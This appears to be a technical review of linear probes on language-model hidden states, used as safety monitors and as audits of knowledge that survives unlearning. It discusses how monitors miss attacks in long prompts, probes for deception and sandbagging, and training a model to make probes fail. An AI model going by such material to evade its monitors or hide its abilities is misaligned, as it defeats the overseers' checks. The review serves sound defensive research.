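All of these results concern LREs. Valer and colleagues used trained probes to show that LREs miss some linearly readable relations, so a predictor of LRE faithfulness may partly predict when the Jacobian method works.

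These comparisons don't cover symmetry or composition. Christ and colleagues' dataset labels each relation as symmetric or not, but they don't compare the results for the two groups.

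## Linear probes that watch a model in use

LREs do worst on relations with hundreds of possible answers, such as a company's chief executive. A probe that monitors a chatbot in use usually has only two possible answers, for example whether or not a user wants help with a cyberattack. Its developers can also train it on thousands of examples of each answer. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have built monitors of this kind.

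### From hidden states to an alarm

A live probe adds little computation because the model already computes the hidden states. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a linear probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A separate monitor with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

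Developers' probes differ in which layers they read. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) read one layer from the middle of Google's model. Anthropic's probe joins the states from every layer into one long vector. It is still linear, and it worked better than probes that used fewer layers.

A probe produces a score for each token, and the monitor has to pool these into a single score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of doing this:

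- the mean of all the scores
- the score of the last token
- the highest score
- the highest average over any run of, say, 40 tokens
- a weighted average in which tokens with higher scores count for more (softmax)
- a weighted average in which a second trained vector sets the weights (attention)

With the mean or the last token, the whole monitor is linear, because averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average state. The other rules apply a linear map to each token but combine the results non-linearly. An attention probe, for example, computes

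Σ exp(q · hⱼ)(v · hⱼ) / Σ exp(q · hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the state at token j, v scores the token and q determines how much that score counts.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. Probes that combined activations across tokens by attention, softmax or the mean worked best, and those that used only the last token did consistently badly. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels conversations as high-stakes.

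The monitor raises an alarm when the pooled score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more attack requests but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attack requests, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions.

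False alarms on ordinary requests get such a large weight because harmful requests are rare. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag 999, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

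A monitor that can stop an answer halfway also needs a suitable training method, because the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges can start with the same harmless text before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the predicted probability of harm towards one half throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over the last 16 tokens and weight each position's training loss in proportion to exp(z), where z is that average. A position with z = 3 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3. A confident false alarm adds a lot to the loss, while a low score in the harmless opening of a harmful exchange adds almost nothing. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of harmful exchanges the probe missed, and using both worked best.

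### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Because most of a probe's alarms may be false, developers usually combine it with a slower, more accurate monitor. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe alone classifies cases that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a prompted language model classifies the rest. When the probe passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. The margins of error are wide, but the saving is clear, since one version of the combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

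McKenzie and colleagues send the cases closest to the median probe score to a second monitor and average the two monitors' scores. This works well on their test sets, where half of the conversations are high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between high and low stakes. In real traffic, most conversations are low-stakes, so the median case would probably be easy.

Anthropic's system looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the linear probe's score exceeds a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task also reads the exchange. The final score is

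0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe-based system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. In earlier tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

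In July 2026, OpenAI introduced activation classifiers, its name for monitors that read hidden states, with two of its GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when a classifier raises an alarm, the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. On a deliberately difficult test set, the full layered system of monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. These figures don't show how much the activation classifiers contribute.

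A probe can pause an answer only if it keeps up with the model. Commercial servers process many users' requests together, and the position of each request in the computation changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that tracks these positions. It lets operators run a probe inline, where it can stop an answer, or alongside the model, where it can only observe. Operators who run a probe inline must also decide whether the answer should continue if the probe fails or takes too long.

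### Why long prompts defeated the linear probe

Google's tests show that a linear probe can do well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. On short prompts, one with mean pooling missed 13.7% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 8.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On very long prompts, it missed 99.1%. The researchers had trained it only on shorter prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

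Averaging can cause this. Suppose a probe scores each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request at 5 and every other token in the prompt at −1. The mean is 2 in a 200-token prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, even though the request's tokens still score 5 each.

Taking the highest score instead causes the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token in a harmless prompt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens will set one off 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens will do so 59% of the time.

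Kramár and colleagues found both problems:

| Monitor | Attack requests missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | False alarms on harmless security conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
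| Probe found by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error also covers other tests, including short prompts. The researchers selected the probe in the fourth row for further study. It takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. The automated search used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at similar solutions.

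Pooling, not the linear map, caused the failure on long prompts. Switching the same kind of linear probe from the mean to the highest moving average cut the share of missed requests from 99.1% to 1.7%, but caused many more false alarms. Whether a fully repaired probe could stay linear at each token is less clear. All of Google's attention probes first pass each hidden state through a small neural network, so the table doesn't separate the effect of better pooling from that of the network.

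None of these monitors is secure against people who deliberately try to evade it, which Kramár and colleagues describe as an extremely hard problem.

### Adding higher-order terms

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, provide a more direct test of whether a linear map is enough. They start with an ordinary linear probe, freeze its weights and add terms of higher degree one at a time:

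w₀ + w · z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ · z)² + Σ μᵣ(vᵣ · z)³ + …

Here z is the average hidden state of a prompt, and the other symbols are trained numbers and vectors. The squared terms let the probe multiply features together, which a linear probe cannot do. In the Othello example, the colour of a stone was the product of two numbers, a and b. Since

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

two squared terms are enough to read the colour.

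If harmful prompts had a structure like that, the extra terms should help a lot. The researchers trained probes with terms up to the fifth degree on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The table gives F1 scores on the test set as percentages.

| Model | Linear probe | With higher-order terms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
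| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

Higher-order probes were only slightly more accurate than linear ones, and ordinary neural-network probes did no better. Harmfulness therefore seems to be mostly linear in these models, at least after averaging over a prompt. The gains were larger for some kinds of harmful prompt, with accuracy up to 10% higher than a linear probe's.

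The linear probes scored 95–98% on validation data but 10 to 12 points lower on the test set. Non-linear probes recovered only a small part of that loss. For this target, changing the set of prompts lowers the score much more than restricting the probe to a linear map does.

To limit the compute used by the extra terms, the monitor can calculate the linear score first and add the next term only if the result is uncertain. On Gemma, this often performed as well as using every term, with only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

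### Harmful requests, false statements and deception

A probe that checks whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack is looking for a property of one text. Many prompts share each answer (k is 43,400 in WildGuardMix), and the probe only needs to recognise a broad category, which linear maps can often detect well.

Whether a statement is false depends on how its parts fit together. Suppose a hidden state encodes the country and the city in a statement about capitals separately. A linear probe adds a score for the country to a score for the city, so

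score(France, Paris) + score(Italy, Rome) = score(France, Rome) + score(Italy, Paris)

If both true statements score above zero, at least one of the false ones must too, which is the same problem as in Othello. A linear truth probe can work only if the model has combined the country with the city, for example by comparing the city named in the statement with the capital it has learned for that country. Llama-3.1-8B seems to combine them, since Valer and colleagues could read its judgements of truth with a linear probe.

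A model that writes "The capital of Italy is Paris" may be deceiving someone, but it may also be making a mistake, writing fiction or quoting a user. It deceives someone only if it has the right answer available and presents the wrong one to that person as true. A linear probe can therefore detect deception only if the model has combined what it knows, what it is writing and whom it is addressing into a single feature that represents deception. A model can deceive without computing such a feature.

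Evidence on how well these probes generalise is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for truth failed simple generalisation tests. They also cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes reliably detected deception across varied datasets.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test, in which one team trained models to hide their abilities during evaluations (sandbagging) and another team tried to identify those models. Linear deception probes correctly indicated sandbagging in one model across many tasks and were much more effective than methods that used only the models' text. But they also gave false alarms on unrelated behaviours that the first team had added as distractions. The second team found the scores hard to calibrate and didn't know how far to trust them.

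The probes for high-stakes conversations performed more consistently, with an average AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training data. But the studies use different models and measures, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the structure of the target. Training data are another likely cause, because a developer can collect thousands of harmful requests from users, whereas most examples of deception come from models that researchers have instructed or trained to deceive.

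### What a probe adds to reading the text

Instructions to deceive can also leave evidence in the text, so a probe may detect the instruction or a written admission instead of the deception. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026) removed textual evidence of the behaviour and found that probes' AUROC fell by 10 to 30 points, which would take a probe at 0.95 down to between 0.65 and 0.85. Removing text also changes the hidden states that the probe reads, which may explain part of the fall.

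*Probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a probe that was meant to detect whether a model was aware of being monitored but had learned to detect a single tag in the prompt. Removing the tag reduced the probe's AUROC from a perfect 1.00 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while removing a random passage of the same length made little difference.

Even probes that generalise well can depend on particular words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency".

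This reliance on text matters less when the probe's target is present in the text, as a request for help with a cyberattack is. A probe that detects the request there works as intended and uses little compute. The reliance matters more for a deception probe, which is most useful when the text shows no sign of deception.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor gains from the hidden states that produced an answer. They asked four models whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, and added a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. This monitor was a small set of extra trained weights inside the model, which is more flexible than a linear probe.

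The researchers trained one monitor on the original hidden states and others on states from altered versions of the same conversation. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

| What the monitor received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 |
| Same text with an added system prompt | 0.95 |
| Same text in a different chat format | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 |
| No hidden states, only the model's relative confidence in its answer | 0.92 |

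Across the four models, using the original states instead of the best altered version raised AUROC by at most 0.014. The gain was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint made a difference. The text predicts the model's behaviour poorly in those cases, and all the monitors performed worse on them.

This doesn't show that an ordinary text classifier would do as well, because every altered conversation still went through the same model and the monitor could use that model's internal response to the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets up a comparison that would answer this question, testing a probe, a strong reader of the visible text, and a combination of the two on the same cases.

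Two results from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that probes pick up information that text classifiers miss. Their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. But both classifiers were language models trained in a similar way, so adding a very different kind of text classifier might have helped as much as adding the probe.

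*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested linear probes on passages where a model's written reasoning no longer mentioned that it might be in a test. Probes trained on non-coding tasks still distinguished tests from real use in coding tasks, with an AUROC of 0.81 for a Nemotron model and 0.71 for a smaller Qwen model. But the hidden states in those passages also depend on the prompt, so the probes may have partly detected differences between test prompts and real ones.

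Invented facts would allow a cleaner test of deception probes. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of people to Oslo and the other half to Rome, teach a model where each person lives, and then get it to give the wrong city for some of them. A text reader that hadn't seen the training data could only guess whether "Ann lives in Rome" was false. If a probe could identify the false answers about people left out of its own training data, it would have to be using what the model had learned. To show that the probe detected deception and not just falsehood, the test would also need cases in which the model wrote the same false sentences as fiction or quotation.

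## Probing a model for hazardous knowledge

An audit for hazardous knowledge is meant to determine what a model could tell someone who got past its safeguards, whereas a live monitor checks one conversation at a time. Developers try to keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text or by unlearning. The model then does badly on questions about the dangerous topic, either because it lacks the answers or because something stops it from producing answers it still has. In principle, probes on hidden states could distinguish these cases.

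### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They serve as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The benchmark leaves out the most sensitive information and covers neighbouring topics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

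The same paper introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains the model to minimise

average of ‖h − cu‖² on hazardous text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

where h is the hidden state at one layer, h₀ is the original model's state for the same token, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes all hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector. The second keeps the states for ordinary text where they were. In Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU changes weights only in layers 5 to 7.

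The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

A score near chance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting hidden states while the model runs, without changing any weights. Switching the method off restores the original model, so all the knowledge must still be there. Researchers still measure forgetting by WMDP accuracy, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026).

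The biology score of 31% after RMU may be too low to reflect ignorance alone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest option scores 46% on these questions. A model that had never studied virology could still use that trick, so the lower score suggests that RMU disrupts how the model handles the questions. RMU also damages harmless knowledge, lowering Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%.

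Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that RMU and three other unlearning methods damaged models' harmless knowledge. They generated harmless questions that the original models could answer, and up to 98.7% of them drew irrelevant or nonsensical replies after unlearning. A search program had selected these questions because they made the unlearned models fail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary questions would fail.

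### Linear probes on the unlearned models

Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe with four outputs at every layer of the models to pick the correct option. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at all layers. The researchers took this as evidence that RMU had not just hidden the knowledge, although they also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it edits only three layers.

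The result is weaker than it looks, because RMU leaves everything below layer 5 of Zephyr unchanged. In those layers, the unlearned model computes the same hidden states as the original, which answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, yet the probes still scored near chance. A near-chance score at those layers therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. Probing the original model at every layer would show where the probes can detect the knowledge, but Li and colleagues describe probes only on the unlearned models.

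The probe also has to predict a letter from A to D, not the hazardous fact itself. B may stand for a virus in one question and a laboratory method in the next, so a probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the options with what it knows and represented the letter it selects in a consistent way. In the terms used for relations, the subjects are questions, the answer set has four members, and k is about 318 for the biology questions. Such a small answer set should suit a linear probe, but if RMU interrupts the comparison, the probe fails even if the facts survive in earlier layers or in the weights.

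### How an output can hide what a state contains

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that unlearning often stops a model from outputting information without erasing it from the model's hidden states. They start with a theorem about the last layer's state and the model's linear output map.

Suppose the scores for "2005", "2004" and "2000" are 3, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the state moves in a direction that adds 2 to every score, the scores become 5, 3 and 2, and the probabilities don't change. The state could encode any fact as a position along that direction without affecting the output.

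The theorem allows for directions that are only nearly invisible. Let ε be the largest change in any token's score, beyond a shift common to all tokens, when the state moves one unit in the direction. Let μ be the average position along the direction for each possible answer, and let τ² be the variance of random noise around μ. Then

information about the answer in the state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

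information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ)

N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which equals the variance of μ if μ is normally distributed. With a variance of 15, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the state contains at least 2 bits of information about the answer, and the output contains at most about 0.002 bits. Reducing ε lowers only the bound on the output.

This shows that a model's output can omit knowledge that its state still contains, but not that any unlearning method produces such a gap. The first bound includes anything the state has copied from the prompt, whereas the second covers only what the output adds to the prompt. Recovering a fact from copied text doesn't show that the model learned it. The theorem also assumes noise that is independent of the prompt, whereas in an ordinary model the prompt determines the state completely. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model,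 and evidence about ordinary models has to come from the experiments.

### The generative probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues used a generative probe, which writes out an answer instead of choosing a multiple-choice letter. For each layer, they copied the unlearned model's output map and retrained the copy to produce correct answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained each copy on 80% of the questions in the forget set, the material the model was supposed to forget, and tested it on the other 20%.

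When the answer to a question is "Yoko Ono", the probe reads the model's state at the end of the question and picks a first token, perhaps "Yoko". The model then processes "Yoko" as part of its input, and the probe reads the new state to pick the next token. The first step is usually the hard one because, once "Yoko" is in the text, even a model that has forgotten the fact may be able to supply "Ono" from its general knowledge of names.

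The researchers tested the probe on three datasets:

- TOFU has questions about invented authors. The forget set contains 400 questions about 20 of them, which the model had learned through fine-tuning.
- MUSE-News has BBC articles. One task is to continue 100 articles word for word, and the other is to answer 100 questions about the news.
- WMDP-Bio contains the biology questions without their options, so the probe has to write the answer.

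On TOFU, probes on the hidden states recovered more than the outputs revealed for almost all unlearning methods. On MUSE-News, some methods cut word-for-word copying in the output from 56.3 to almost zero on a 100-point overlap score, but probes still recovered substantial parts of the articles. On the news questions, probes on the final layers scored higher than the outputs for every method.

One test question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. Three unlearned models output 2004, 2001 and 2000, while probes on layer 28 gave 2005 for all three. The models already had the first three digits right, so the probes had to correct only the last one, which makes this weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. The test set has only 20 of these questions, so each is worth five percentage points.

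In an earlier multiple-choice comparison on WMDP-Bio, RMU had the lowest score at 31.2%, followed by SimNPO at 41.6% and NPO at 42.5%. SimNPO and NPO train a model to give forbidden answers a low probability. The ranking reversed under the generative probe, in which a language model graded the answers, with RMU leaking substantially more than either SimNPO or NPO.

### Linear probe or answer format?

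Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that standard linear probes could miss knowledge that unlearning leaves behind, but the generative probe they describe is also linear. At each step, it applies a linear map to the hidden state at one layer and picks a token from the resulting scores. The non-linear computation happens between steps, when the model processes the words written so far. The experiment therefore doesn't show that linear maps can't extract the remaining knowledge. If the generative probe really recovers the forgotten facts, a linear map can extract at least the first word of each.

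The four-letter probe chooses a letter after the model has read four options, while the generative probe writes words after the model has read only the question. A letter is either right or wrong, but a written answer can earn partial credit. The generative probe is also much larger, with about 131 million weights for Zephyr compared with about 16,000 for a four-letter probe. It learns from full answers on the same subject.

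*Deep Ignorance* provides evidence that question format alone can change which method looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with models that had undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles hidden states on hazardous text. Circuit breaking scored better on multiple-choice questions, but filtering scored better when the researchers hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. They used no probes in this comparison, so linear maps did not cause the reversal.

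RMU's design suggests one reason the format might matter. Suppose RMU turns a hazardous state into cu + r, where cu is a large push along the direction u and r is a small remainder that still encodes the fact. A readout can be trained to ignore u and read r, but the model's later layers can't adapt this way. They rescale each state before processing it, which shrinks r because the push along u is so large, and they may never compute which option is correct. A readout trained to name the fact would then succeed where one trained to read the chosen letter fails.

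A direct test would use the generative probe to score the four options of each question. If it picked the right option much more often than the letter probe did, linearity would not explain the earlier failure. To test linearity separately, researchers could train a small non-linear network to predict the letter from the same states the linear probe used.

### A model that never learned the material

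Part of the apparent leak may come from the probe itself. If Reisizadeh and colleagues used every biology question, the WMDP probe was trained on about 1,000 correct answers, enough to learn what a typical answer looks like and which terms are common. Some unlearned models score almost nothing at the output, so a probe that restores fluent biological prose could raise the score even if it recovers no facts. On TOFU, the researchers describe splitting the questions but not the fictional authors they are about, so the probe may have learned about an author from some questions and used this on others.

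To measure these effects, one would train the same probe on a model that was never trained on the material. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with an "original" model, but on TOFU and MUSE-News that model had learned the forget set. They describe no model that hadn't, so it is unclear how much of any probe's score reflects remaining knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that could fill this gap for biology. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions without visible answer options. If a generative probe did equally well on a filtered model and an RMU model of the same kind, its success on the RMU model would not be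 evidence that the model had retained hazardous knowledge.

A linear probe can also test whether a model has an answer without reading what the answer is. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe used the hidden state just before the answer to distinguish questions a model could answer from those it consistently got wrong. Its AUROC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B, compared with at most 0.60 for predictions based on question length or the popularity of the subject. But the comparison left out questions that the models only sometimes answered correctly. The probe was also trained on what ordinary models could say, so it may classify an unlearned model as ignorant simply because unlearning has changed the model's hidden states.

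Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model to make their generative probe fail. It minimises

forgetting loss + α × loss on material to keep − β × loss of the best probes

so the model gains when the probes do worse. On the stag party question, the probe's answer for the PARS model began "2 Silicon Valley techies". PARS did better than most rivals on both datasets where the researchers tested it, TOFU and MUSE-News, but the paper's claims go beyond its results. The introduction reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, whereas the results table gives a score of 13.0, down from 26.7 for the original model. It also credits PARS with 61% less word-for-word recall after retraining than the rival method SAM, although the scores in the table, 26.8 and 41.3, differ by 35%. An auditor should also test a PARS model with a different kind of probe, because its training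 specifically targets this one.

### Measuring what unlearning leaves behind

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, included a model that never learned the material. They used linear probes to try to detect whether a text belongs to the forget set, which is a yes/no relation, rather than to read out answers.

The researchers trained one probe on the original model's states and one on the unlearned model's, and required the two to make the same predictions. What the probes can still predict under this constraint is an estimate of the information that both models share, which the researchers call residual knowledge. Information that only the original model has counts as unlearned. A yes/no label contains at most one bit. These are the results in bits for Llama on TOFU:

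| Method | Unlearned | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | – | 0.002 |

The retrained model's score is almost zero, so the texts alone don't reveal which set they belong to. The other methods leave information that a linear probe can detect. RMU leaves the least, but still about 40 times as much as retraining. The ranking is the same for Gemma and Qwen.

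The exact figures are less reliable. Unlearned and residual information add up, by definition, to all the information about the label in the original model's states. That total should be the same for every method, because they all start from the same model, but for Llama it ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU.

Residual information seems to matter in practice. It correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of attacks that recover forgotten material by fine-tuning, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model has memorised a text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that knowledge suppressed by unlearning often returns after brief retraining, even on unrelated text.

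RMU thus looks best in one audit and worst in another. The audits used different data, but they also tested for different things. A model may lose the signs that a text is familiar and still be able to produce the answer, or the reverse. On TOFU, where Goel and colleagues found little residual information after RMU, Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question from a smaller Llama model. They measured how often at least one was correct, and RMU scored 96.7%, the highest of any method. But the original model scored only 84.3%, and unlearning can't teach a model new facts, so some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. These become more likely as a model's answers become more varied.

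### Sorting hazardous knowledge by structure

"Hazardous knowledge" covers several kinds of information, and a monitor that detects one kind may miss another. The examples in the table are harmless but have the same structure as hazardous ones.

| Kind of knowledge | Harmless example | Structure | What a multiple-choice question tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a category | Whether a mushroom is edible | Few answers, many subjects for each | The category itself |
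| Near-unique value | The melting point of an alloy | Almost as many answers as subjects | Recognising the value among four |
| Ordered procedure | How to develop a film | Many steps in a fixed order | Usually a single step |
| Conclusion from harmless parts | Which trains connect, given separate timetables | A composed relation | The conclusion, but not whether the model has the parts |

Category membership is similar to the targets that linear probes read best, such as whether a request is harmful. A near-unique value is more like the name of a company's chief executive, which LREs almost never recover. Someone trying to build a weapon would probably need exact values and working procedures more than categories, so the most dangerous knowledge may be among the hardest for a linear monitor to read.

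Multiple-choice tests obscure this difference because every answer is one of four letters. One sample question in WMDP is about which of four mutations often arises in a certain laboratory process. Without the options, a model would have to produce one specific mutation out of a great many. The letter probe only has to detect which option the model favours, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether a probe could read the mutation itself.

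WMDP tests procedures only in pieces. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. A generative probe could in principle write out a whole procedure, but the model would process each step before the probe produced the next. A correct sequence might therefore show only that the model can work out later steps from earlier ones, even if no single hidden state contained them all.

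Many of the cybersecurity questions test a skill more than stored facts. About 880 of the 1,987 fall into categories for reviewing assembly code, program functions or network packets. A probe for stored facts is a poor test of this skill, because the model has to work out the answer from the material in the question.

Dangerous conclusions that a model can draw from harmless facts are the hardest to audit, because nobody may think to remove those facts. The user can also supply facts the model lacks. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did well on hazardous biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A probe run on the question alone could correctly show that such a model lacks the answer, even though the model could give it after a single web search.

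## What a negative probe result is worth

When a probe finds no knowledge of a hazardous fact in a model, an auditor needs to know how often the probe misses knowledge that is there. Without that rate, the auditor can't tell whether the negative result is strong evidence that the knowledge is absent or almost no evidence.

### Sensitivity and false positives

A probe's sensitivity is the share of facts known to the model that the probe finds. Its false-positive rate is the share of facts unknown to the model that the probe reports anyway, for instance by chance.

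Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 facts, of which the model knows 500, and the false-positive rate is 0.02. The probe then gives a null result for 490 of the 500 unknown facts. A probe with a sensitivity of 0.88 also misses 60 known facts, so the model knows 60 of the 550 facts with null results, or 11%. A probe with a sensitivity of 0.07 misses 465 known facts, so the model knows 465 of the 955 facts with null results, or 49%. The probability that the model knew a given fact was 50% before the test, so a null result from the less sensitive probe barely lowers it.

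In general, if p is the probability that the model knows the fact before the test, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate, the probability after a null is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A 50% prior may be too low for an unlearned model, which could often answer the same questions before unlearning. The table also gives results for a 90% prior.

| Prior and result | Sensitivity 0.88 | Sensitivity 0.07 |
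|---|---|---|
| Prior 50%, null | 11% | 49% |
| Prior 50%, positive | 98% | 78% |
| Prior 90%, null | 52% | 90% |

The two sensitivities are illustrative values, taken from the faithfulness scores of GPT-J's LREs for capital cities and fathers. The false-positive rate is an assumption. Faithfulness isn't quite the same as sensitivity, because it counts only first-token matches.

Even the higher figure is uncertain. On OLMo, Rohweder and colleagues found a similar score for capitals, 87.5%, or 21 of 24 countries. A 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 69% to 96%. If the true sensitivity were 69%, a negative result would still leave a 24% chance that the model knows the fact, assuming a 50% prior. They also tuned the LRE on the countries they scored, so the true sensitivity is probably somewhat lower than the score.

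A high AUROC doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, because AUROC measures ranking and an alarm depends on a threshold. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) describes a direction that separated a fine-tuned model from its original version with an AUROC of 1.000. In 342 test cases where the model continued an unsafe answer that the researchers had started for it, the score never crossed the threshold.

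### Why repeated nulls don't add up

An auditor could try to make up for low sensitivity by testing many facts. Suppose the model knows either all or none of 50 people's fathers, and a probe with a sensitivity of 0.07 and a specificity of 0.98 detects none of them. If the results were independent, each negative would multiply the odds that the model knows the fathers by 0.93/0.98, and all 50 would lower the probability from 50% to about 7%.

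But the misses probably share a cause. Rohweder and colleagues describe linearity as a property of a whole relation, not of single facts. If no single linear map fits the father relation, an LRE that misses one father will probably miss the others too. In the extreme case, where a probe finds either every fact in a relation or none, 50 nulls give no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 49%. Trying more layers or prompts has the same problem if the model stores the facts in a form that no linear map can read.

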